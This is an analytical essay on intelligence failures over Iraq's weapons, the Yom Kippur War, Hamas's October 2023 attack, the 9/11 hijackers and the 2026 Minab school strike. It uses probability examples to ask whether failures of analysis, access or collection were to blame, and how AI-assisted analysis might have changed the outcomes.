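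If Iraq's history alone made weapons 3 to 1 likely, discarding worthless evidence leaves the odds at 3 to 1. According to *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, the Hudson Institute's review of the book, Jervis thought the failure lay in the certainty of the estimate, which CIA director George Tenet summed up as a "slam dunk". Jervis doubted that hard questions from policymakers would have changed the answer substantially. He also noted that few people would have noticed the same lapses if Iraq had turned out to have the weapons.

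The commission's conclusions were closer to this view than its harsh language suggests. It criticised the agencies for never producing, in 12 years, a paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. But it thought that considering that possibility would probably not have led analysts to the truth.

### Evidence that might have changed the answer

Critics can point first to the failed searches, which should have made analysts somewhat less confident, though not enough to reverse their estimate. Years of searching had found no mobile factories, and a CIA memorandum took this to mean that they were "well hidden". Analysts who reason this way can never discover that they are wrong. However, as with the Soviet missile sites, a failed search is strong evidence only if it would probably have found what was there. About five large road tankers could hold 100 tonnes of chemical agent, and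 inspectors had missed important parts of Iraq's programmes before.

The dissents on the tubes are a better argument against Jervis. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy Department's technical findings and said the evidence did not add up to "a compelling case" for a full nuclear weapons effort. It had largely the same evidence as the CIA, so better analysis could have changed the nuclear judgment as well as the confidence in it. The bureau still believed Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear capabilities, and no agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

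The inspectors' findings came after the estimate, so they test whether the intelligence agencies updated their views. Inspections resumed in late 2002, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. It also examined documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq and immediately recognised them as forgeries. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, an error any competent software could have caught. The US embassy in Rome had received the documents in October 2002, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

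By then a perfect reasoner would have thought a nuclear programme unlikely. It would also have lowered its estimate for chemical and biological weapons, although a few months of inspections could not show that a country the size of California had none. The US agencies barely changed their estimates, and in January 2003 they repeated the figure of 100 to 500 tonnes.

### Why Saddam's behaviour misled everyone

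The Survey Group concluded that Saddam needed to disarm so that the UN would lift the sanctions that were ruining Iraq's economy, but also wanted Iran and his enemies at home to believe that he might still have the weapons. In 1991, after inspections proved more intrusive than he had expected, he ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamil to destroy the undeclared stocks in secret. Iraq kept no proper record, so it could not later prove that the stocks were gone. It went on obstructing inspectors even when it had no weapons to hide, partly because a thorough inspection would have revealed its weakness to Iran.

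Saddam's own generals believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction until he told them otherwise in December 2002, and some senior officials still believed in March 2003 that he was holding something back. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, thought that only six or seven senior officials had known of the decision to halt the programmes.

CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that they could have concluded Iraq was not rebuilding its programme only if a very well-placed, reliable human source had given them specific information. To settle the whole matter, the source would have had to be one of those six or seven people, still in a position to know in 2002 and able to say where the destruction had taken place so that inspectors could dig there. The commission thought that without such a check, doubts would have remained even about a member of the inner circle.

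Hussein Kamil defected to Jordan in 1995 and, according to the UN record of his interview, told inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons. But his defection also prompted Iraq to release documents proving that it had concealed much more than it had admitted, which made its denials even harder to believe. By 2002 he was dead and his testimony was seven years old. High rank alone would not have made a source reliable. In September 2002 a foreign service reported that a senior Iraqi official had spoken of chemical weapons production, but the official later denied having said so.

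### What an honest "probably" was worth

Lower confidence can change a decision even when the most likely answer stays the same. Suppose officials want to invade only if Iraq has the weapons. Invading a disarmed Iraq would do 100 units of harm, while waiting for inspections would do 10 and reveal the truth. If officials think weapons are 95 percent likely, waiting prevents an average of 5 units of harm (0.05 × 100), less than the 10 it causes. At 70 percent, Iraq still probably has weapons, but waiting prevents an average of 30 units, so they should wait.

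Real inspections could not guarantee the truth, and the president's decision probably did not depend on the estimate, which the agencies wrote in about three weeks at a senator's request. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2016), a politics blog, notes that some in the administration treated uncertainty about Iraq's weapons as itself a reason for war. For them, an honest estimate of a 70 percent chance that Iraq had the weapons would have supported the same policy as an overconfident estimate of 95 percent. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, another review of Jervis's book, adds that presidents seldom want to hear analysts' doubts, because they have to persuade the public to support a policy and live with its consequences.

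The estimate also judged that Saddam was unlikely to use such weapons against the United States or give them to terrorists unless the United States invaded, as Paul Pillar, who oversaw the agencies' analysis of the Middle East at the time, points out. This judgment weakened the case for war but had little effect. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) quotes Pillar's view that President Bush would have seen his case for war "stood on its head" if he had read the report. The Arms Control Association likewise separates the intelligence failure from a policy failure that the commission did not examine.

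Calibrated confidence levels might have mattered more to other people. Powell spent days removing doubtful claims from his speech and would probably have dropped the claim about mobile factories if he had known that it depended on one man whom no American had vetted. Members of Congress, who voted on the use of force that October, might have asked for inspections first. The estimate did state that the agencies had "little specific information" on chemical stocks, but the warning appeared in the same sentence as the figure of 500 tonnes.

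### Replaying the October estimate

A perfect reasoner with the same evidence would have reached a different nuclear judgment, concluding that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the other signs, such as orders for magnets and machine tools, were too thin to show a revived programme. It would still have thought that Iraq probably had some chemical or biological weapons, as Jervis argued, but left out the claims of renewed production and large new stocks.

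Access to **all holdings** would have weakened the case further. The reasoner would have seen the CIA's internal messages about Curveball, the DIA's notice that another source was a fabricator, and the satellite schedules that helped explain the extra lorries. It would also have found several informants who said that Iraq had no such weapons, one of whom said that admitting this would be suicidal in the Middle East. Intelligence officers had dismissed such claims as disinformation. The claims might have lowered the probability of chemical or biological weapons to about 50%, though any figure is a guess. They could not have settled the question, because a regime hiding weapons would have spread the same story.

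**Control of tasking** would have helped most with the remaining technical doubts. The reasoner could have obtained the Italian rocket's specifications. It could also have made the National Security Agency act on a 2000 recommendation to check one source of Iraqi signals for messages about weapons. The agency was slow to follow this up and, by its own account, discovered only in late 2002 that the Iraqis communicated this way. But the reasoner could not have ordered Germany to hand over Curveball, or placed an agent among the few people who knew what Saddam had done in 1991. Analysis was the limit on the nuclear question. On chemical and biological weapons, better analysis could have shown officials how little they knew, but only better collection could have established that the weapons were gone.

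## Israel in 1973 and 2023: warnings that were held and discounted

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. On 7 October 2023, about 5,000 people crossed the border fence from Gaza in an attack led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled the territory. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Both times, Israel had already collected much of the evidence it needed to foresee the attack, but senior officers explained it away. These are the strongest cases for the view that analysis, rather than collection, limits intelligence.

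### What Israel knew before Yom Kippur

On 25 September 1973 King Hussein of Jordan secretly visited Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir. He told her that Syrian forces were in position to attack, and that he thought Syria would act with Egypt. On 1 October the Egyptian army began a large exercise beside the Suez Canal, across from Israeli forces. Air photographs taken on 4 October showed an unprecedented build-up of troops and guns there. That night the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria.

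Israel also had a spy in Ashraf Marwan, an aide to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and the son-in-law of the previous president. Late on 5 October he told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the war would start the next day. He expected it at sunset, but it began at about two in the afternoon.

Most of the earlier signs had an innocent explanation. Egypt had held exercises by the canal before, and Syria had reason to fear an attack because Israel had shot down a dozen of its aircraft in September. The evacuation of Soviet families was harder to explain. A quarrel with one Arab government might have led Moscow to send families home from that country, but they were leaving Egypt and Syria at the same time, while both countries had armies massed at the front.

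Military Intelligence, the army directorate responsible for warning of war, still thought an attack unlikely. Its head, Major General Eli Zeira, relied on an assumption that Israelis later called "the conception". Under this assumption, Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could hit Israeli air bases, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. The assumption was based on excellent secret sources, including Marwan, and for a time it was correct. But in October 1972 Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons. Israel received reports of this change, but the directorate kept its assumption. On 5 October 1973 it listed Egypt's preparations at length and then judged war improbable, reasoning that Egypt still considered itself too weak.

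Some junior officers disagreed. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the army's Southern Command, wrote two papers in the first days of October arguing that the Egyptian exercise was cover for an attack. His superior did not pass them on.

The Agranat Commission, a state inquiry led by the president of Israel's Supreme Court, concluded in 1974 that Military Intelligence had received plenty of warning signs but misread them because it held to the conception. The commission recommended removing Zeira and the chief of staff, David Elazar. It also wanted other bodies to produce their own assessments, so that a single directorate could no longer set the national view.

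### The devices that were switched off

Israel also had listening devices planted in Egypt, known as the "special means of collection". According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), they picked up telephone and cable traffic, as well as conversations in the rooms where they were placed. Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, were certain that the devices would reveal any move towards war.

A few months before the war, one device fell into Egyptian hands. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that from June 1973 the directorate used the others only for tests, which lasted a few hours every few weeks. Only Zeira could order them switched on. The commander of the signals intelligence unit urged him to do so before the war, but Zeira was afraid of exposing them.

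Other leaders did not know this. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*, the army planned to call up its reserves, two-thirds of its fighting strength, only if the devices produced evidence of an imminent attack. Four or five days before the war, Elazar asked Zeira whether they were on, and Zeira led him to believe they were. Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 failure, believes Zeira deliberately deceived Elazar and Dayan. In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Raz re-examines that charge and asks how likely the devices were to have given any warning.

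Whatever Zeira's motive, the leaders mistakenly believed the devices were on, so they took the silence as evidence against war. Suppose Elazar thought war had a 30 percent chance. If working devices would stay silent 10 percent of the time before a war and 95 percent of the time otherwise, their silence should lower his estimate to about 4 percent. But devices that are off are silent whether or not war is coming, so his estimate should have stayed at 30 percent. Bar-Joseph's article *The “Special Means of Collection”* (2013) calls this misunderstanding the missing link between Israel's wealth of information and its failure to mobilise in time.

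The belief that war was unlikely also made it seem sensible to leave the devices off. Suppose that switching them on carried an expected loss of 20 units from the risk of exposure, and that they had an even chance of giving a warning that would prevent 1,000 units of loss in a war. At a 1 percent chance of war, the expected gain is only 5 units (0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000), so the devices should stay off. At 10 percent it is 50, and they should be on. An analyst who wrongly settles on 1 percent will therefore decline to collect the evidence that could correct him. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) recounts that the commission criticised Zeira's caution and wrote that "the existence of the sources is not an end in itself".

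### Jericho Wall

In the late 2010s Raad Saad, Hamas's head of operations, drew up a plan to overrun the Israeli division guarding the Gaza border and attack nearby communities. Israel called the plan Jericho Wall. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, Israeli intelligence obtained a general version in 2018 and a more detailed one in May 2022. Most senior officers who discussed it thought it described the force Hamas wanted to build someday. Southern Command's worst-case scenario was an incursion by about 70 attackers at two points, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, which draws on the inquiries the Israeli military published in February 2025.

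Analysts never assembled the plan's full history. In August 2021 new intelligence described a similar large-scale attack, and Fox News reports that officials did not connect it with the 2018 material. Some senior officers who reviewed the plan in its last year did not know how old it was. Its age made it harder to dismiss as a daydream, because Hamas had kept developing it for five years while raising and training the units to carry it out. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023 after leading both Military Intelligence and Southern Command, first heard of Jericho Wall after the attack.

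"V", a non-commissioned officer in the signals intelligence service Unit 8200, noticed that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. Lawfare describes three written warnings over six months from a junior officer, apparently V, about exercises that simulated raids on civilian and military targets. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes an email V sent shortly before the attack, warning that "it is no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel had answered V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." Soldiers who watched the border on camera also reported that Hamas was practising attacks on tanks and trying to disable cameras.

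The exercises were strong evidence against the belief that Hamas was incapable of such an attack. They did not prove that Hamas had decided to attack, since armies rehearse many plans they never use, and they did not reveal a date. *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, in The Times of Israel, describes the military's inquiry into its own assumptions. The inquiry found that officers thought Hamas did not want a large war, that the border fence would stop an invasion, and that intelligence would give early warning of any attack. Each belief made it seem safer to keep fewer troops at the border.

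### The night of 6 October 2023

The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had secretly arranged for Israeli SIM cards to reach Hamas's elite fighters. Fighters who switched on the cards might be preparing to enter Israel. By 4.30 on the morning of the attack, 45 cards were active.

Officers thought Hamas was holding an exercise. Connecticut Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) says the Shin Bet's agents dismissed the cards because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) instead reports that Hamas activated many more cards this time, over a wider area, but agrees that earlier activations had turned out to be exercises. According to Zitun, Hamas first planned to invade during the Jewish holidays of autumn 2022 and then postponed. If that year's activation was part of the preparations,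 officers were wrong to treat it as a false alarm, and the precedent misled them in 2023, though this is a guess.

The cards were informative even if every earlier activation was an exercise. Suppose a mass attack had a 1 in 2,000 chance on any given night, and Hamas switched on the cards before nine in ten attacks but on only one in a hundred other nights. Activation would then be 90 times as likely before an attack as on another night, so detecting it would raise the chance of attack to about 4 percent. An exercise would still be by far the most likely explanation, but a 4 percent chance of attack is ample reason to wake the soldiers.

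The cards were one of at least five warning signs that night, which also included suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. Other signs were reassuring. The border was unusually quiet, and a leak suggesting that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders gave Hamas a defensive reason to raise its readiness. In July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, had said that Hamas could surprise Israel only if Israel mistook its preparations for an exercise or for a reaction to fear of an Israeli attack. Finkelman was in charge of Southern Command that night and made both mistakes.

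Halevi was more suspicious. Ilnai reports that Halevi wrote "Do not think this is nothing" on a sheet of paper at home and listed the dangers he could imagine, which were a landing by sea and a raid through a tunnel, but not a mass invasion. At about four in the morning, before the attack began at 6.29, he ordered some reinforcements but told his officers to avoid visible moves that might reveal the SIM card operation. They carried out only some of his orders. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* says that Halevi and Finkelman decided not to raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division.

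### What was missing and what was misjudged

Israel's collection in Gaza had serious gaps. In 2018 Hamas uncovered an Israeli undercover operation in Khan Yunis, and the exposure badly damaged the Shin Bet's network of agents. The service later recruited more agents, but according to Israel National News's summary of the Shin Bet inquiry, it struggled to use them in a closed territory. A senior official told Ilnai that Hamas was the hardest of Israel's targets to get intelligence from, through either agents or intercepts.

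Other gaps were deliberate. *How years of Israeli failures on Hamas led to a devastating attack*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Deccan Herald, found that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios a year before the attack because it considered this a waste of effort. The military's inquiry adds that the unit concentrated on Hamas's leaders and had a policy of not tracking lower-ranking commanders and fighters. As in 1973, Israeli intelligence believed an attack was unlikely and so cut back collection that might have shown otherwise.

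The table separates the main gaps in collection from the failures to use what Israel had.

| | October 1973 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Held and misjudged | The build-up by the canal, Hussein's warning, the Soviet evacuation | Jericho Wall, V's warnings, the SIM cards |
| Held but not shared | Siman-Tov's papers; the fact that the devices were off | The plan's full history; Unit 8200's growing concern |
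| Within reach but not collected | Conversations near the devices | Radio traffic and the phones of junior fighters |
| Hard to collect | The exact hour of attack | The date, which Hamas kept to a small circle until the last day |

The Israeli inquiries disagree about how much evidence there was. One published in February 2025 said that nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of the attack in advance. In November 2025 a committee of experts under retired Major General Sami Turgeman reviewed the military's inquiries. Its summary, quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, said that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". The two statements are compatible if the first means that nobody knew an attack was coming that morning. On whether Israel had reason to expect an invasion, V's warnings support Turgeman's committee.

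The record is still incomplete. Turgeman's committee found some of the military's inquiries unsatisfactory and said that nobody had properly investigated the handling of Jericho Wall. Retired Major General Roni Numa was still working on that question in July 2026, according to Israel National News. Three years after the attack, there was still no state commission. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports critics' fears that evidence will disappear and memories will become confused.

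### Would a machine have learned the same assumption?

An AI's answer would have depended on what it read and how its makers trained it. From May 2021 onwards, the official assessment was that Hamas did not want to provoke a war. A model that read only finished reports would have encountered this view repeatedly and might have treated the repetition as confirmation. If the directorate had also trained the model on its own past reports and had senior analysts grade the model's drafts, the model would have learned to write what those analysts already believed.

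A warning system trained on past events would have had a different weakness. Its training data would have included SIM card activations that were followed by no attack, and no example of a mass invasion from Gaza, so it could easily have learned the same rule as the officers.

In September 2023 Southern Command set up "red teams", groups assigned to challenge accepted views, to re-examine whether Hamas was deterred. They largely agreed that it was, although V and one or two other junior analysts concluded the opposite. The evidence therefore did not force anyone to accept the shared belief, but telling the red teams to question it was not enough to overcome it. V had concentrated on what Hamas's fighters were practising, while the red teams were asked about the intentions of Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, who was working hard to mislead Israel about his plans.

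That deception would have been a problem for an AI too. Hamas sought long-term understandings with Israel while it prepared to attack, so even the raw intelligence contained evidence for the official view. But Hamas could not fully hide its training. An AI with access to the files could have matched each exercise to a page of the plan and linked the versions of 2018, 2021 and 2022. It could also have read far more Arabic than the directorate's analysts. The military's inquiry found that those analysts did not understand Hamas's language and culture well enough, according to Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*.

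The AI's users could also have checked whether it had inherited the assumption by running one copy on all the files and another on the intercepts, photographs and agent reports without the directorate's conclusions. A large difference between the two estimates would have shown how much the first copy was relying on the official view. The comparison would not have removed Hamas's deception from the evidence, and it would have worked only if the directorate had kept the raw material and given the AI access to it.

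The 1973 assumption would have been harder to drop in one respect, because it came from Israel's best sources. A machine that weighted those sources properly would have started with the same assumption. To drop it in time, the machine would have had to treat it as a report of what Sadat thought before October 1972 and give newer reports more weight.

*50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) quotes Bar-Joseph's view that in 1973 many people in Military Intelligence warned of the danger and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. If Bar-Joseph is right, a machine that had learned the directorate's typical view would have done more harm in 2023, since there were fewer dissenters to contradict it.

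### Would leaders have acted?

In 1973 Israel's leaders discounted the build-up for a week, then acted within hours on the word of one well-placed spy, Marwan. On the morning of the attack, Meir approved a large call-up of reserves but refused to strike first because she feared losing American support. Hacohen (2020) argues in *The Yom Kippur War* that politics had made a first strike nearly impossible anyway. A machine's warning, based on the same signs the leaders had discounted, might have persuaded them less than Marwan's did.

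False alarms made warnings harder to believe, as Betts would expect. In spring 1973 the Israeli army went on an expensive alert for an attack that did not come. Zeira had predicted that there would be no war, which strengthened his position that autumn. Even an accurate AI system might have lost credibility in the same way in 2023. If it had detected Hamas's preparations in autumn 2022 and again at Passover 2023, it would have issued two sound warnings. Hamas postponed the attack both times, so by October users might have stopped heeding the system's warnings.

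Political leaders were not very receptive either. In July 2023 the head of Military Intelligence went to Israel's parliament to warn that the country's internal conflict was encouraging its enemies, and only two members came to hear him. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu refused to meet Halevi, who wanted to give the same warning. But the officers were worried mainly about Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and other allies of Iran, so this does not show that Netanyahu would have ignored a specific warning about Hamas. He says he never received one.

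Commanders could also have taken precautions that needed no political decision. The military's inquiry concluded that the army could have improved its readiness that night without exposing its sources. An estimate of 4 percent, with a note that the worst case was an invasion by thousands, might have persuaded Halevi, who was already uneasy, to order such precautions. Officers who thought the danger was "almost zero" had no reason to take even the easy ones.

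### How the replays come out

A perfect reasoner with the file that Military Intelligence had on 5 October 1973 would probably have judged war more likely than not before Marwan's message arrived. It would have recommended calling up the reserves at least a day earlier than Meir did. Access to all holdings would have strengthened that warning, because the reasoner would have known that the listening devices were off and would not have been reassured by their silence. With control of tasking, it could have switched them on, although nobody can be sure what they would have picked up. Israel already had enough evidence to mobilise, so analysis was the limiting factor.

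For 2023, the result depends more on whose information a perfect reasoner is given. With only what Halevi knew that night, it would have seen enough risk to put the division on alert, but it would not have predicted a mass invasion. The senior analysts had the attack plan and V's warnings. Given their information, it would have concluded during the summer that Hamas could invade and might do so, and it would have recommended more troops on the border.

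With access to all the intelligence Israel held, an AI could have connected the plan's history, the exercises and the signs from the night before the attack. The military's inquiry judged that an alert would have been likely if any single authority had seen the full picture. According to a Channel 12 report cited by Israel National News, staff at a Unit 8200 base learned the day before the attack of unusual activity at Hamas weapons stores, but passed this on only by email, on the eve of a holiday. An AI would have read the email at once, and the warning might have helped.

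The reasoner would still have lacked the date until the last day. Its best chance of learning the date sooner was to control tasking. The number of Hamas members who knew of the operation grew from dozens to hundreds by Friday evening, and a service monitoring junior fighters' radios and phones might have noticed, unless Hamas had kept them silent. Those extra hours would have mattered a great deal. With an alert at three in the morning, 671 soldiers would have been awake, but they would still have faced thousands of attackers at dawn.

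## September 2001 and the Minab school strike of 2026: facts held in files that did not connect

Israeli officers read Jericho Wall and discounted it. In two American failures, the people best placed to act never saw the decisive fact, although another office of their government had written it down.

Access limits what an analyst can know, though governments tend to discuss it as a question of which software to buy or which computers may hold secrets. A file she cannot open, like the customs record in the border example, helps her no more than one that nobody collected.

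Some facts also matter only in combination. An immigration record shows that a Saudi named Khalid al-Mihdhar landed in New York on 4 July 2001, along with thousands of other visitors. A CIA file shows that a man of that name had attended a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia. Together, the records show that an al-Qaeda associate was in the United States. No analyst, however clever, could draw that conclusion from either record alone.

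### Two hijackers in the files of four agencies

Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar were two of the five men who crashed American Airlines Flight 77 into the Pentagon on 11 September 2001. The 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, described what US agencies had known about the two men.

In late 1999 the NSA intercepted communications about men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, two of whom were about to travel to Kuala Lumpur. The NSA had enough information in its database to work out that Nawaf was probably Nawaf al-Hazmi. But it saw its job as answering requests from other agencies, and none of them asked. With the surname, the State Department could have found that its consulate in Jeddah had given Hazmi a US visa in April 1999, within days of giving one to Khalid al-Mihdhar.

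The CIA learned Mihdhar's full name as he travelled, and in early January 2000 it obtained a copy of his passport with its US visa. An FBI officer working in the CIA's bin Laden unit drafted a message to tell the FBI, but a CIA officer told him to hold it. Another CIA officer wrote in a cable that the FBI had copies of the documents, but investigators found no sign that anyone had sent them.

On 8 January the men flew to Bangkok, where the CIA lost them. A week later Hazmi and Mihdhar landed in Los Angeles. The CIA learned of Hazmi's flight in early March, but it told nobody outside its counterterrorism centre and put neither man on the State Department's watchlist. The agency's inspector general later found that 50 to 60 people had read at least one of six cables about the two men's travel. The officers were concentrating on a meeting abroad, and no manager was responsible for following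 the case from one country or agency to the next.

The two men settled in San Diego under their own names. Hazmi was in the telephone directory, and they rented rooms from an FBI informant. The FBI officer who handled the informant had no reason to ask about them.

Mihdhar left the country in June 2000. That October al-Qaeda bombed the USS *Cole*, an American destroyer, in Yemen and killed 17 sailors. On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst and a CIA analyst showed photographs from the Kuala Lumpur meeting to the FBI agents investigating the bombing. The agents got Mihdhar's name but did not learn about his visa. The FBI analyst thought she could not tell them more, because some of what she knew came from NSA reports that had restrictions on sharing with criminal investigators. The FBI also kept intelligence work separate from criminal cases, a division its staff called "the wall", partly to stop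 prosecutors from using intelligence wiretaps to get around the stricter rules for criminal ones. The CIA analyst knew about the visa but believed he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information.

Two days later the consulate in Jeddah gave Mihdhar another visa, and on 4 July he returned to the United States.

On 21 August an FBI analyst working at the CIA found the old report of Hazmi's flight. By the next day she had learned from immigration records that Mihdhar was back. Both men went on the watchlist on 24 August, too late to keep them out. FBI headquarters then excluded the *Cole* investigators from the search because of the wall. The commission found that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. The investigators could have looked for Mihdhar as part of the *Cole* case, and the NSA had already approved sharing its information with them. The search went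 instead to an inexperienced agent as a "routine" request, which gave him 30 days.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The apparent target was a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

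Reported death tolls differ. Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 adults died. Twenty-five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports that at least 175 people died, including about 120 children. Iran Prism (2026), a little-known website, reports that the rights group Hengaw had confirmed 58 victims after three weeks. Hengaw was counting people it could name, so its figure is a minimum.

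The school building had once been part of the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says that between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the school and the base, watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. These changes were visible from above. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a play area appears on Google Earth by 2017, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed about 40 publicly available satellite images of the area from the past 25 years. The school had also had an online presence for years.

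### How the old label survived

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the military's main record of possible targets in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule.

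In 2019 an analyst noticed that the naval site seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the target database, so the site's entry there did not change. According to the senators' letter, analysts reviewed the site several more times without updating the entry.

Such data goes out of date because enemy buildings change while the records do not. A former senior defence official explained that specialists designate a building as a target years in advance and may not review it again until someone is considering a strike (*Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, Reader Supported News, reposted from The Guardian). Intelligence officers are supposed to check older entries against fresh imagery before a strike, according to The New York Times (2026).

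Lack of access may not explain the whole error. The Decoder reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence and play area were already there, and a careful analyst could have recognised a school without seeing the separate note.

### A thousand targets in a day

Military staff planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the US software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite imagery, radar, agents' reports and other data in one program. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target the AI has detected, compares the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for Maven. Albergotti (2026) says in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran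 school strike* that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven probably did not discover the Minab site. Albergotti's sources thought the site came from a list compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. If they were right, the software mainly helped the military strike targets already on the list faster.

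CNN reported in July that, according to its sources, senior officers had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the officers did so for "expediency", because they were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war. A summary of CNN's report by China's state news agency, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), adds that the warnings appeared in both MIDB and MARS. Under pressure from the Pentagon, staff first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened US forces. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, went forward without being updated.

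That order made sense for protecting American troops. But it left the fixed sites unchecked, even though they were the easiest to check and a mistake there could be disastrous for civilians.

### An investigation that few people can read

The Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Cohen reports that Central Command has had the findings since April but let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although it might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. By early July nobody had asked the DIA for its usual in-depth review of the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that it was taking time because the failures went back years.

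In mid-October the report was still unpublished, and Bloomberg reported that officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The public account of what went wrong therefore depends heavily on anonymous officials.

### Did AI cause the error or miss a chance to prevent it?

The case against the AI is that it sped up the use of stale data. Bloomberg's September account of the unreleased investigation listed several causes, including overreliance on AI, outdated intelligence and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarises that account, though its headline goes further than its text. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about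 the site, and it did not. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Just Security adds that a tool like Maven could have "laundered" the old label by making it look like fresh analysis.

An example with invented numbers shows how speed could do this even if the software made no mistakes of its own. Suppose 300 targets have entries that nobody has updated for ten years, and that each year 0.5 percent of such buildings become schools, clinics or homes. About 15 of the 300 would now be civilian. Several hours of checking that caught nine in ten of these would leave one or two on the list, while a few minutes of checking that caught three in ten would leave about ten.

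The opposite view is that AI with wider access would have caught the error. Albergotti argued in March, before Bloomberg's account appeared, that people had missed changes in satellite pictures and public information that software could have found. Even a scan of Iranian business listings had turned up the school. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) mentions US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021 that killed civilians, so such errors are older than the current generation of AI. After the Minab strike, Palantir enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people had missed. The company says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in that data.

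Using AI to read satellite pictures might not prevent such errors. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Those figures are old, and a program could have caught the Minab error without difficult image recognition by looking up the site's coordinates in the tool that held the 2019 note.

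The two views are compatible. Maven could spread the error quickly if it was connected only to the old database. It could have stopped the error if it had also been connected to the analyst's note and a public map, its makers had designed it to look for conflicts, and someone had been required to resolve them before the strike.

### Why agencies keep their files apart

An intelligence report can reveal its source. If four people attended a meeting, an accurate account of it puts all four under suspicion, and one of them may be the source. Intelligence services therefore put such reports in compartments that only named people can open. Adding readers may help analysts make connections, but it also increases the risk that a spy will see the report.

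Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for two decades, searched the bureau's case files for signs that his colleagues suspected him. The FBI arrested him in February 2001, while Hazmi was living in the United States, so American agencies had a recent example of the harm a trusted insider with broad access could do.

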